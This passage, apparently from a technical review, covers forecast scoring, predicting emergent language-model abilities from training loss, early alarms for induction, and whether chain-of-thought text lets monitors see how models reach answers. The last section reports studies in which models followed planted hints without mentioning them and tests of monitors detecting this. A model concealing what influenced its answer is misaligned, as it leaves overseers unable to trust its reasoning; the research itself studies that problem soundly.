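Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. If the user applies A with a slope of 0.7 to four tasks and one was chosen wrongly, that task cancels the saving from one of the others. The mean saving falls from 0.098 to 0.049, which still beats B. With two wrong choices, it falls to zero.

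The same reasoning gives the general value of a fallback. Under the assumptions of the dilution formula, a single line through all cases explains p²r² of the variance, where p is the share of cases inside the regime and r is the correlation there. With a fallback, the error is 1 − r² inside the regime and 1 outside, so the average error is

p(1 − r²) + (1 − p) = 1 − pr².

The explained variance is now p·r² instead of p²·r², an improvement by a factor of 1/p. In the earlier example, where a tenth of cases fell inside the regime, it rises from 0.64% to 6.4%, but the predictor still doesn't help with the other nine-tenths.

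If average outcomes differ inside and outside the regime, the fallback forecast for each group should be that group's average. The forecast used for comparison should use the same two averages, or the predictor will get credit for information that comes from the regime variable alone.

Squared correlations can also make a useless predictor look good. In a small sample, chance correlations are negative as often as positive, so they roughly cancel when averaged, but their squares are always positive and don't cancel. With n normally distributed cases per task, a predictor unrelated to the outcome has an expected squared correlation of 1/(n − 1). With 26 cases per task that is 0.04, the same as B's figure. Researchers should therefore fix the slopes and the fallback on earlier data, then measure how much the predictor reduces error on new cases compared with the fallback. A forecast worse than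 the fallback then gets a negative value.

### Tasks whose outcomes do not vary

On some tasks every case has the same outcome, such as when a language model fails all ten attempts. A predictor's correlation with the outcome is then undefined, because the formula divides by the outcome's standard deviation, which is zero. Such tasks are common in AI evaluation, including in the tests of coding agents that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined.

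Leaving these tasks out means selecting cases by outcome. Suppose one predictor gave a 10% chance of success before each of the ten failures and another gave 90%. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.81, but this difference is lost if the task is left out. It is also lost if both predictors are given a correlation of zero. Entering zeros also lowers the average by an amount that depends on how many tasks were too easy or too hard, so averages from different sets of tasks are no longer comparable.

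A decomposition that Biegert and colleagues use shows what such tasks can still reveal:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score of always forecasting the average outcome. Discrimination is how much better than that the forecasts score once they are corrected to match the outcomes on average, and miscalibration is how much worse they score without the correction. For the forecaster who always said 100%, uncertainty is 0.0475, discrimination is zero and miscalibration is 0.9025. When outcomes don't vary, uncertainty and discrimination are both zero, so the whole score is miscalibration. These tasks therefore test whether the stated probabilities are right, but not whether the predictor can distinguish successes from failures.

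To include them in a single figure, researchers can add up the squared errors over all tasks before dividing:

skill = 1 − (total squared error of the predictor / total squared error of the fallback).

A task with no variation then causes no problem, as long as the fallback makes some errors overall. The fallback has to come from earlier data, because the average of the outcomes being scored would have no error on a task that never varies. Researchers can still report correlations for the tasks that vary, along with the number of such tasks.

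### Scoring by decisions

Squared error gives no direct answer to whether a forecast is good enough to act on. Net benefit, a measure from medical research, does this by asking what happens if someone acts whenever the stated probability exceeds a chosen level t:

net benefit = true alarms / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of cases. The level t expresses the relative costs. A harbour master who would close the harbour at a 10% chance of a storm accepts up to nine needless closures for each storm caught, so each false alarm costs 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, of the benefit of a true one. The table applies this to the three storm forecasters. It gives net benefit per 100 days, measured in storms caught, so a perfect forecaster would score 5.

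| Close the harbour above | Always 100% | Always 5% | 40% on ten days, 1% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 10% | −5.6 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 50% | −90 | 0 | 0 |

The skilled forecaster helps only people with an intermediate probability threshold for closing the harbour. Someone who would close it at a 0.5% chance closes it every day, whichever forecaster they follow. Someone who would close it only at 50% never does, because even the skilled forecaster never gives a probability that high. A predictor's usefulness can therefore be limited to a range of costs as well as to a set of cases.

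Net benefit and the Brier score are closely related. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Brier score is proportional to the loss from wrong decisions, averaged evenly over all decision thresholds from 0% to 100%. Critics in medicine objected that this includes thresholds no doctor would use. If doctors' thresholds for ordering a biopsy fall between 5% and 20%, the other 85% of the range is irrelevant to them. The paper proposes averaging over only the plausible range, which is useful when people agree roughly but not exactly on how bad each kind of error is.

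Most machine-learning researchers use neither measure. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, using a language model to help classify them, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences. Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, so it gives false alarms and missed events the same weight. In the storm example, a predictor that never gives a warning is 95% accurate.

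Net benefit reflects only which side of the level a probability falls on, so at a level of 10%, a forecast of 11% scores the same as one of 99%. The result also depends on the cost ratio. Evaluators should state this ratio before seeing the outcomes, because otherwise they could choose one that favours a particular forecaster.

### Keeping a score over all cases

Lerch and colleagues conclude that the only remedy for the dilemma is to consider all available cases. Local scores that are threshold-weighted also use every case, but the conclusion is still a good reason to publish an ordinary score beside them. The ordinary score uses far more data and doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It also exposes a forecaster who does well on extremes by raising false alarms.

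The global score alone would not have shown the large differences between Taggart's two systems, which nearly tied overall. His method makes it easy to report the global score alongside the scores above and below the threshold, because those two scores add up to it. If a change to a model improves its score above the threshold, the score below the threshold shows whether forecasts of ordinary cases became worse, and by how much.

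## Training loss as a predictor of when abilities appear

Developers of language models have few cases on which to test forecasts of what their next model will be able to do, because they usually train a large model only once. They can forecast the training loss well, which falls smoothly as models and training data grow. On some tasks, however, accuracy does not improve until the loss has fallen below a certain value.

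During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over many tokens. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%, for the right token, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%.

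### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on twelve tasks. On eight of the tasks, including a trivia test and HellaSwag, accuracy rose from the start as the loss fell.

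On the other four tests, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. These tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the maths word problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. Chance on MMLU is 25%, because each question has four options. Checkpoints from models of different sizes had about the same accuracy when they had the same loss.

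Du and colleagues rescale accuracy so that chance is zero, then model it as f(L) when the loss L is below a threshold η and as zero otherwise. Loss is therefore both the predictor and the variable that determines where the predictor is informative. Correlations pooled over all checkpoints largely hide this threshold. Loss and accuracy correlated at −0.90 on MMLU and −0.87 on GSM8K, compared with −0.99 on the trivia test. An analyst who saw only the MMLU figure would probably conclude that loss predicts accuracy throughout training.

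Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed close to chance on the four tasks, so a developer with a small budget might see no sign of the later improvement.

A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of data, the loss of a model with N parameters roughly follows

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the lowest loss that any size could reach, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to data. Setting L equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which accuracy starts to rise:

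N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

This size is very sensitive to the threshold. Suppose L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.1. If accuracy starts to rise at a loss of 2.15 instead of 2.20, the model has to be almost three times as large. Du and colleagues read their threshold of about 2.2 from plots and give no confidence interval, so that value would be a poor basis for planning a training run.

The value also applies only to Du and colleagues' own models, because loss depends on the training text and how the developer divides it into tokens. They found the same link between loss and accuracy in two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but could not check the threshold in either. The largest Pythia model was still at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released intermediate checkpoints.

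### How a metric can create a jump

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The definition comes from Wei and colleagues, who listed 137 such abilities in 2022. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes this definition as the most used in the academic literature. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the sudden jumps in performance come mainly from the metrics researchers choose.

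Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a five-token answer right with probability p⁵.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match, five tokens | Exact match, ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% |

The two increases in accuracy per token are equal, but the first adds 14 points to the five-token score and the second adds 42. With ten tokens, the early progress is almost invisible. A model with a true score of 0.1% has an 82% chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test, so a small test would show scores staying at zero and then rising suddenly.

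This example has no breakpoint. The logarithm of the exact-match score is five times the logarithm of the accuracy per token, so plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. A developer who measured accuracy per token could have forecast the whole curve from small models. Real errors are not independent, since a model that gets the first digit of a sum wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong too, but the main point still holds.

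### Replies from continuous metrics

If the choice of metric fully explained the threshold, the threshold should disappear with a metric that changes smoothly. Du and colleagues tested two such metrics on MMLU and C-Eval. One of them, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, stayed at the chance level of 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, just as accuracy did.

The other was the Brier score, with squared errors summed over the four options. This score improved before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. A model that always puts 100% on option A is right a quarter of the time and has an average score of 1.5. One that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, which is much better, although it is no better at identifying the right answer. Above a loss of 2.2, no model scored better than 0.75. In forecast-scoring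 terms, only miscalibration had fallen, while discrimination was still zero.

Du and colleagues make the same objection to the 2023 analysis, in which the jumps vanished on four tasks scored with the Brier score. They believe the reported scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, chance corresponds to a score between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on the task, and only the largest model did better than chance. Their guess is plausible, since one of the smallest model's scores would otherwise be too low.

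These results are good evidence that the flat stretch in MMLU accuracy is real. They don't show a jump, because accuracy climbs gradually once the loss is below 2.2. The 2023 argument was mainly about jumps, so both sides could be right about their own examples. Either way, someone who has only models with a loss above 2.2 can't extrapolate MMLU accuracy.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

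In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which predictability is lost. The group included all three people who had made the mirage argument a year earlier. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely a model's score followed the computing power used to train it.

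On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100% reduced that share to about 40%. The share was no higher for the Brier score, and it was lower for accuracy.

The rescaling makes the result depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 2% to 4%, while its probability for one wrong option rises from 1% to 6% and the others stay near zero. The loss on the correct answer falls from 3.9 to 3.2, but the model now chooses the wrong option. To predict accuracy, a researcher must therefore also predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities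 of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but that for a given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over questions doesn't cancel out this variation.

Part of the last drop, from probabilities to accuracy, arises because accuracy on a single question is either right or wrong. Suppose every model above a certain amount of computing power answers a question correctly and every model below it gets it wrong. With many models, the rank correlation between computing power and correctness is √(3q(1 − q)), where q is the share of models that are right. This exceeds 0.75 only if q is between 25% and 75%, so even a perfectly predictable question often fails the test. The drop from 90% to 40% is more convincing because both scores are continuous.

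This account explains why accuracy can be erratic while loss falls smoothly, but it neither confirms nor refutes a threshold. The correlations cover the whole range of computing power, so a low correlation could come from scatter throughout that range or from a flat stretch at its beginning.

### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Most plots of ability against size show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers.

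At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some runs handling the longer sums well and others failing. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped. Suppose successful runs score 80%, failed runs score zero, and the chance of success at four sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises steadily from 16% to 64%, but someone who trains one model per size will see a jump at a point that depends partly on luck.

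The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also found clusters in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last layers to random values 80 times and retraining it each time on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero while others scored 25% or more. When MMLU made up more than 20%, all runs scored around 25% or higher.

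Scores near zero on a four-option test mean that a model has not learned to reply with one of the options, so the split in this experiment mostly reflected answer format rather than knowledge. Format probably can't explain all of the threshold that Du and colleagues found, since models improved from the start on their reading-comprehension test, which has a similar format to MMLU.

### What would count as a real boundary

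Du and colleagues consider a boundary real if performance is at chance on one side of a certain loss and better on the other, regardless of model size or metric. By the logic of the mirage argument, the change would also have to be abrupt on a metric that varies smoothly, in a test large enough to measure very low success rates. Accuracy on MMLU meets the first standard but not the second, because it improves gradually after the threshold.

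Zhao and colleagues look for the boundary in the distribution of runs. In their addition task, no model below a certain size generalised. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when they varied depth, and at two attention heads (the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to take information from) per layer when they varied width. They regard this size as the minimum capacity for the task, and it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

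Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell propose a stricter standard that does not rely on performance curves, and Berti and colleagues adopt it. Under this standard, an ability is emergent only if researchers can find a simple mechanism inside the model that explains it. Changing that mechanism should then change the behaviour. Researchers have started to test a handful of abilities this way, but most of the 137 on the original list remain untested.

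A forecaster can use a weaker standard, under which a boundary exists where no available measurement predicts later accuracy better than the fallback forecast. That boundary can move if someone finds a better measurement, which is the aim of the most recent work.

### Measuring progress on solutions the model cannot yet write

A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to predict the tokens of someone else's solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (May 2026) recorded how well models predicted each token of complete solutions written by stronger models. They used ten measures, such as whether the next token was among the model's five most likely guesses. They combined each measure with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare ones more weight. The 80 resulting proxy metrics all come from a single pass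 through the solution.

In their first experiment, Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. They chose the combination of metrics using four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 15 possible test pairs. The combination's rank correlation with actual accuracy averaged 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric and 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. Because all the models were capable, the experiment tests how well the metrics rank models more than whether they can detect progress when accuracy is still at its floor.

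The second experiment comes closer to that. A developer trains tiny models on each of 25 collections of training text to find out which collection would produce the best model with a billion parameters. The tiny models' benchmark scores are little better than chance. With models that used about 1/100,000 of the computing power of the full-size ones, the best proxy metric put more than 85% of the pairs of collections in the right order. Matching that accuracy with benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much computing power. However, Patel and colleagues picked the best of the 80 metrics after seeing the results, so a metric chosen in advance would probably do worse.

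Forecasts of the final accuracy of the model OLMo-3-7B on ten multiple-choice tasks used checkpoints from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with computing power.

| Task | Error with proxy metric | Error with loss |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 |
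| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 |

Loss gave the better forecast on three of the ten tasks. Patel and colleagues call the proxy metrics comparable on the tasks where another method did better, but an error of 4.9 points is not comparable to one of 0.1. All ten forecasts are for a single training run, so some of the smallest errors may be due to luck. Patel and colleagues did not try to forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tasks, where models stay at the floor longest and forecasts would be most useful.

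### Abilities that appear at random moments

Even a good forecast for the average run can be wrong about a particular one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much the timing of abilities' appearance varies between runs. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size and up to 154 checkpoints per run.

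In one task, the model had to finish the second copy of a string it had just seen. Baherwani and colleagues counted the ability as present from the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct token the highest probability. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models acquired the ability earlier on average, but the timing varied widely among models of the same size. Results were similar on three other tasks.

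The probability of the correct token, a continuous metric, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so the rise may be less sudden than it looks. Baherwani and colleagues also tested single examples and found that different examples of the same task became solvable at different times, so the average over a large test would rise more gradually. This would help explain how abrupt changes can add up to a smooth loss curve.

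To find the cause, they compared the last checkpoint without the ability to the first one with it. They inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and left everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had most of what it needed but wasn't attending to the right tokens. Krakauer and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, which comes from intervening on a mechanism, but here it covers only elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters.

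### Two alarms with the same correlation

If an ability depends on certain attention patterns, patterns that form earlier might give advance warning of it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests this idea on small models, most with two layers. It studies induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text, a model with this ability predicts B when A appears again. Induction relies on one attention head that attends to the previous token and another, in a later layer, that uses this information to find what followed A last time. The previous-token head has to form first.

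Howe trained 30 models with identical settings and different seeds on an artificial language. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A forecast based only on the settings would give the same step for all 30 models, so it could serve as a fallback but could not predict which models would acquire induction earlier.

He compared two alarms. One fires when the previous-token head reaches a certain strength, and the other when the training loss falls below 2.077, a value he chose with hindsight to make the loss alarm perform as well as possible. Both ranked the runs almost perfectly by when induction appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the first alarm gave a median warning of 975 steps, while the second gave only 50, less than 1% of the time to induction. In at least one run, the loss alarm fired 25 steps after induction had appeared.

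Correlation doesn't measure how much warning an alarm gives, because it doesn't change when every alarm shifts by the same number of steps. An alarm's timing has a correlation of 1 with the event's timing whether the alarm always fires 1,000 steps early or at the event itself. Here the loss dropped because the model had started to copy repeated text, so the loss alarm mostly detected the ability as it appeared. A higher loss threshold would have given more warning, perhaps with a weaker correlation, so 50 steps isn't necessarily the most warning that loss can give.

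Howe had planned to compare the alarms by rank correlation alone. He says this was a mistake and now reports lead time, the number of steps between alarm and event, with every correlation.

### Runs built to produce false alarms

An early alarm is of little use if it also fires when the ability never appears. Ordinary training runs rarely fail to produce induction, so Howe created runs that would, to test for false alarms. In ten runs he removed all repetition from the training text, which left the models nothing to learn induction from. In five others he used one-layer models, which can't perform induction. The previous-token alarm did not fire in any of these runs.

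That result was less reassuring than it looked, because the previous-token head didn't form in the runs without repetition. Howe had expected it to form there and cause false alarms, but in this simple language the head is useful only when the text contains repetition.

He then built a language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition. He blocked induction again and trained ten models. The previous-token alarm fired in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400, although induction never appeared. The alarm had detected a component that induction needs but that a model can also learn for another purpose.

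Howe's remedy was an alarm that fires only when the previous-token head and an early improvement in copying are both present. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did learn induction in this language, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the runs learned it, and the median alarm came 1,900 steps in advance.

An evaluation has to report correlation, lead time and false-alarm rate together, because a useless alarm can do well on any one of them. An alarm that fires at the first step of every run gives the longest possible warning, but it is a false alarm in every run where the ability never appears. An alarm that never fires has no false alarms, and one that fires at the moment of the event has a perfect correlation but no lead time.

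The false-alarm rate also needs a margin of error. Across all of Howe's experiments, the combined alarm did not fire in any of the 33 runs built to lack induction. He calls this certified, but if those runs are a fair sample, the true rate could be as high as about 9% at the 95% confidence level, or 26% for the ten runs in the misleading language alone. Showing that the rate is below 5%, his limit for alarms, would take 59 such runs with no false alarms.

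### When the training settings change

Howe also fixed his forecast before testing it on new runs. He predicted that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the previous-token alarm. This held in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

The fixed gap would have failed under other changes. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the amount of text per step had a similar effect. Howe looked back over 80 runs and found that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to induction. He therefore replaced the fixed gap with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's step number, and induction fell within that range in all five runs at a new learning rate.

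The new range is much wider. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about 6,100 to 7,480, or 1,375 steps instead of 300. The 30 original runs all learned induction within only 1,750 steps of each other. If a developer already knows when runs with those settings tend to learn induction, the rule that works across settings adds little to the fallback forecast.

Howe saw a similar loss of reliability in 466 older runs on a different problem, in which small models first memorise their training examples and learn the general rule much later. An alarm that combined several signals gave 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms. Its warning time fell sharply when training conditions changed, because the changes disrupted the signals that had kept false alarms down.

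Howe does not claim that the method works for the largest models. Researchers know which component precedes induction, but not the precursors of most abilities that worry developers. Someone would also have to train versions of a large model that can't acquire the ability, and training 59 of them would be very expensive.

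## Written reasoning as evidence of how a model reached its answer

Most recent language models write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to find out how the model reached its answer and what influenced it. The text is the predictor, and the process that produced the answer is the outcome being predicted. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers change the question or the text and see whether the answer changes.

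A language model produces each token in one run through the layers of its network, called a forward pass. The number of layers limits how many steps a pass can carry out in sequence. A longer calculation has to extend over several passes, and the model writes down intermediate results along the way. If one pass is enough, the model can reach an answer before writing anything, and the written reasoning may only justify that answer afterwards.

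Emmons and other researchers at Google DeepMind hypothesized in 2025 that a chain of thought is informative about an answer when the model could not have reached the answer without writing, and may be uninformative when it could. The regime variable is the model's need for written reasoning, which depends on how hard the task is for that model.

### Measuring the need for reasoning

The simplest way to measure how much a model needs written reasoning is to test it with and without that reasoning. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) calculates need as accuracy with reasoning minus accuracy when the model answers immediately. A model that is right 95% of the time with reasoning and 40% without has a need of 55 percentage points. But this model could have reached many of its correct answers without writing, so a reader can't assume that any particular chain of thought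 was necessary.

Stricter measures limit how often the model can succeed without reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) classifies a task as requiring reasoning if the model's immediate answer is right at most 1% of the time, and as trivial if it is right at least 99% of the time. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) also uses a 1% limit. This limit excludes most multiple-choice questions, because guessing succeeds more than 1% of the time.

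Both kinds of measure can overstate the need for reasoning if the model performs below its ability when it answers without it. When Dhoot forced models to answer at once, some gave no answer. Counting these failures as errors raised the measured need, most visibly for OLMo-3-32B and gpt-oss-120b. Token limits lowered the measured need for Gemini 3.5 Flash on one task, where it often ran out of tokens while reasoning and did better when it had to answer immediately.

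In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) chose benchmarks known to be hard, kept only the correct answers and assumed that these had required reasoning. They did not test whether each question required it. A language model then graded each chain of thought for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained every step a reader would need to reach the same answer. Five models scored 97% to 99.9% for legibility and 95% to 99.4% for coverage. GPQA, one of the benchmarks, has four options per question, so some of the correct answers probably didn't require reasoning.

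### Hints that a model has to work out

Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions the hints the model uses. Its researchers took multiple-choice questions that Claude had answered wrongly and added a hint to the answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option A. If Claude then answered correctly, they assumed it had used the hint. In these cases, its chain of thought often did not mention the hint.

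METR suspected that these clues were too easy. All three types it copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model it tested, so the models could use them without writing about them. It therefore created 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one of the harder ones, two colleagues exchange emails about a brainteaser, and the answer to the original question is the brainteaser's solution plus four. METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult maths problems whose whole-number answers are almost impossible to guess.

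The models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, often ignored the clues and tried to solve the maths problem instead. METR therefore wrote a prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, and kept only the clues the models used often. This gave 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not work out without written reasoning.

METR judged these runs by two standards. The strict standard required the chain of thought to acknowledge the clue, and the models often failed to do so even when the clue was complex. The relaxed standard required only that the chain of thought show every major step from the clue to the answer. METR found only three plausible failures under the relaxed standard, and in those the model may have solved the maths problem without the clue.

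The relaxed result is close to what the mechanism predicts, because a model that has to write out a calculation to decode a clue will usually leave the calculation in the text. The experiment shows that the models wrote the calculation in readable language, which they might not have done, but it doesn't show that they gave an honest account of where the calculation came from.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, classified runs by whether they had used a clue, based on the chain of thought and without seeing the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 3.8% of those that had not. It did almost as well on trivial clues, so a chain of thought can show that something unusual happened even when it omits the clue. However, the runs without clues used easier maths problems, which may have helped o3 distinguish the two groups. False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use. If one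 run in a hundred used a clue, about four in five of the flagged runs would not have used one.

Dhoot repeated the comparison of simple and complex hints on eleven models from six families. Each model received 60 questions that it could usually answer, with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The simple hint stated the option, while the complex one required a small calculation with letters converted to numbers.

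Dhoot measured concealment as the share of runs in which a model followed the hint without saying so, minus the share in which it chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the result ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, the highest result was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B. With only 60 questions per model, differences of 3 to 5 points could be due to chance, but the gap between simple and complex hints for GPT-5.5 could not.

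This fits the hypothesis, but there are other possible explanations. Dhoot points out that a model might fail to follow a complex hint because it can't decode the hint or because it isn't inclined to follow it. The standard of disclosure also differed. For a simple hint, the chain of thought had to credit the hint, but for a complex one it only had to show the calculation. This difference, which also separates METR's strict and relaxed standards, makes complex hints look better disclosed.

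A second experiment suggests that need isn't the whole explanation. Dhoot measured how much models needed written reasoning to decode five families of complex hints at three levels of difficulty, and found little or no correlation with how often models that followed a hint failed to mention it. Even when models could decode a hint without writing out their reasoning, they concealed it less than 30% of the time. Models therefore often write down reasoning they don't need, at least when nobody has trained or told them to hide it. A chain of thought may still be informative outside the regime where the model needs it, but the task doesn't guarantee that it will be.

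### Changing one step of the reasoning

Simple and complex hints differ in form as well as in difficulty. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate form from difficulty by changing the reasoning. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In one example, they changed "She buys 3 more apples" to "She buys 7 more apples" and updated the total to match.

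If a model carries an error inserted into its written reasoning through to a wrong answer, the text has affected the answer. If it still answers correctly, it has either ignored the error or noticed and corrected it. Researchers can't reliably tell these two reactions apart. Jia and Mu used a language model to classify them, and when they changed its instructions, the share counted as ignoring the error moved from 4% to 89%. Their main results therefore compare only wrong and right answers.

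The error carried through in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (maths problems), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Gemma's normal accuracy on these benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively. The pooled rate of 27.8% doesn't match the rate on any of the three, and it depends on how many cases came from each. Only about a tenth came from GSM8K, and weighting the benchmarks equally would give a pooled rate of 22.4%.

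These three rates don't show that difficulty is the cause, because the alterations differed too. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed numbers and arithmetic signs. On the other two benchmarks, they inserted false claims, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. The same five kinds of false claim carried through more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU, each by 13 to 24 percentage points. Within MMLU, where the format is the same as well as the kinds of claim, the rate rose from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma had 93% accuracy, to 40.7% in formal logic, where it had 48%.

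They then filled in the missing combinations, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult task.

| Alteration | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or sign | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of alteration affected the answer more often on the harder task. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered, since adding one to a number had about the same effect as more than doubling it. In the top row, the increase for changed numbers alone is seven- to eightfold instead of the sixteenfold that Jia and Mu report. Their 3.9% for GSM8K includes swapped signs, which rarely affected the answer, and the rate without them was 8.6%.

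The table also shows that on the harder task, a changed number does far more damage than a false claim. This is hard to reconcile with Jia and Mu's headline result that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained deviance and the kind of alteration for 0.8%. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model fits yes-or-no outcomes. The highest level on their difficulty scale contained only numerical alterations, so the analysis probably attributed part of the effect of changing numbers to difficulty. The percentages are also shares of the explained deviance, which their published rates suggest was only about a tenth of the total.

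Some of the apparent errors on BIG-Bench Hard were scoring mistakes. In a random sample of 60 cases from all three benchmarks, human annotators found that the altered step had led to a wrong answer in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases. The automatic labels put the BIG-Bench Hard rate at 44%. The order of the benchmarks stays the same, but the increase across them is smaller and rests on few cases. Jia and Mu consider the comparison between MMLU subjects their cleanest evidence, and the annotators agreed with the automatic label in every MMLU case marked as carrying the error through.

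They repeated the experiment on two more models. The table gives the share of errors that carried through, with each model's normal accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

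Llama showed the same pattern as Gemma, with higher rates throughout. The pattern was much weaker in the DeepSeek model, whose developers had trained it to reason at length. Its rates did follow its accuracy, although Jia and Mu write that they did not. The rate was lowest on MMLU, where the model was most accurate, and highest on BIG-Bench Hard, where it was least accurate. Only the order of the benchmarks differed from that of the other models, as expected if difficulty depends on the model.

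Jia and Mu suggest that the DeepSeek model's rates were so low because its training taught it to check its work. Another possible explanation is that they altered only the numbered steps the model wrote after it had finished thinking. If the original thinking was still in its context, the model could have found the correct answer there.

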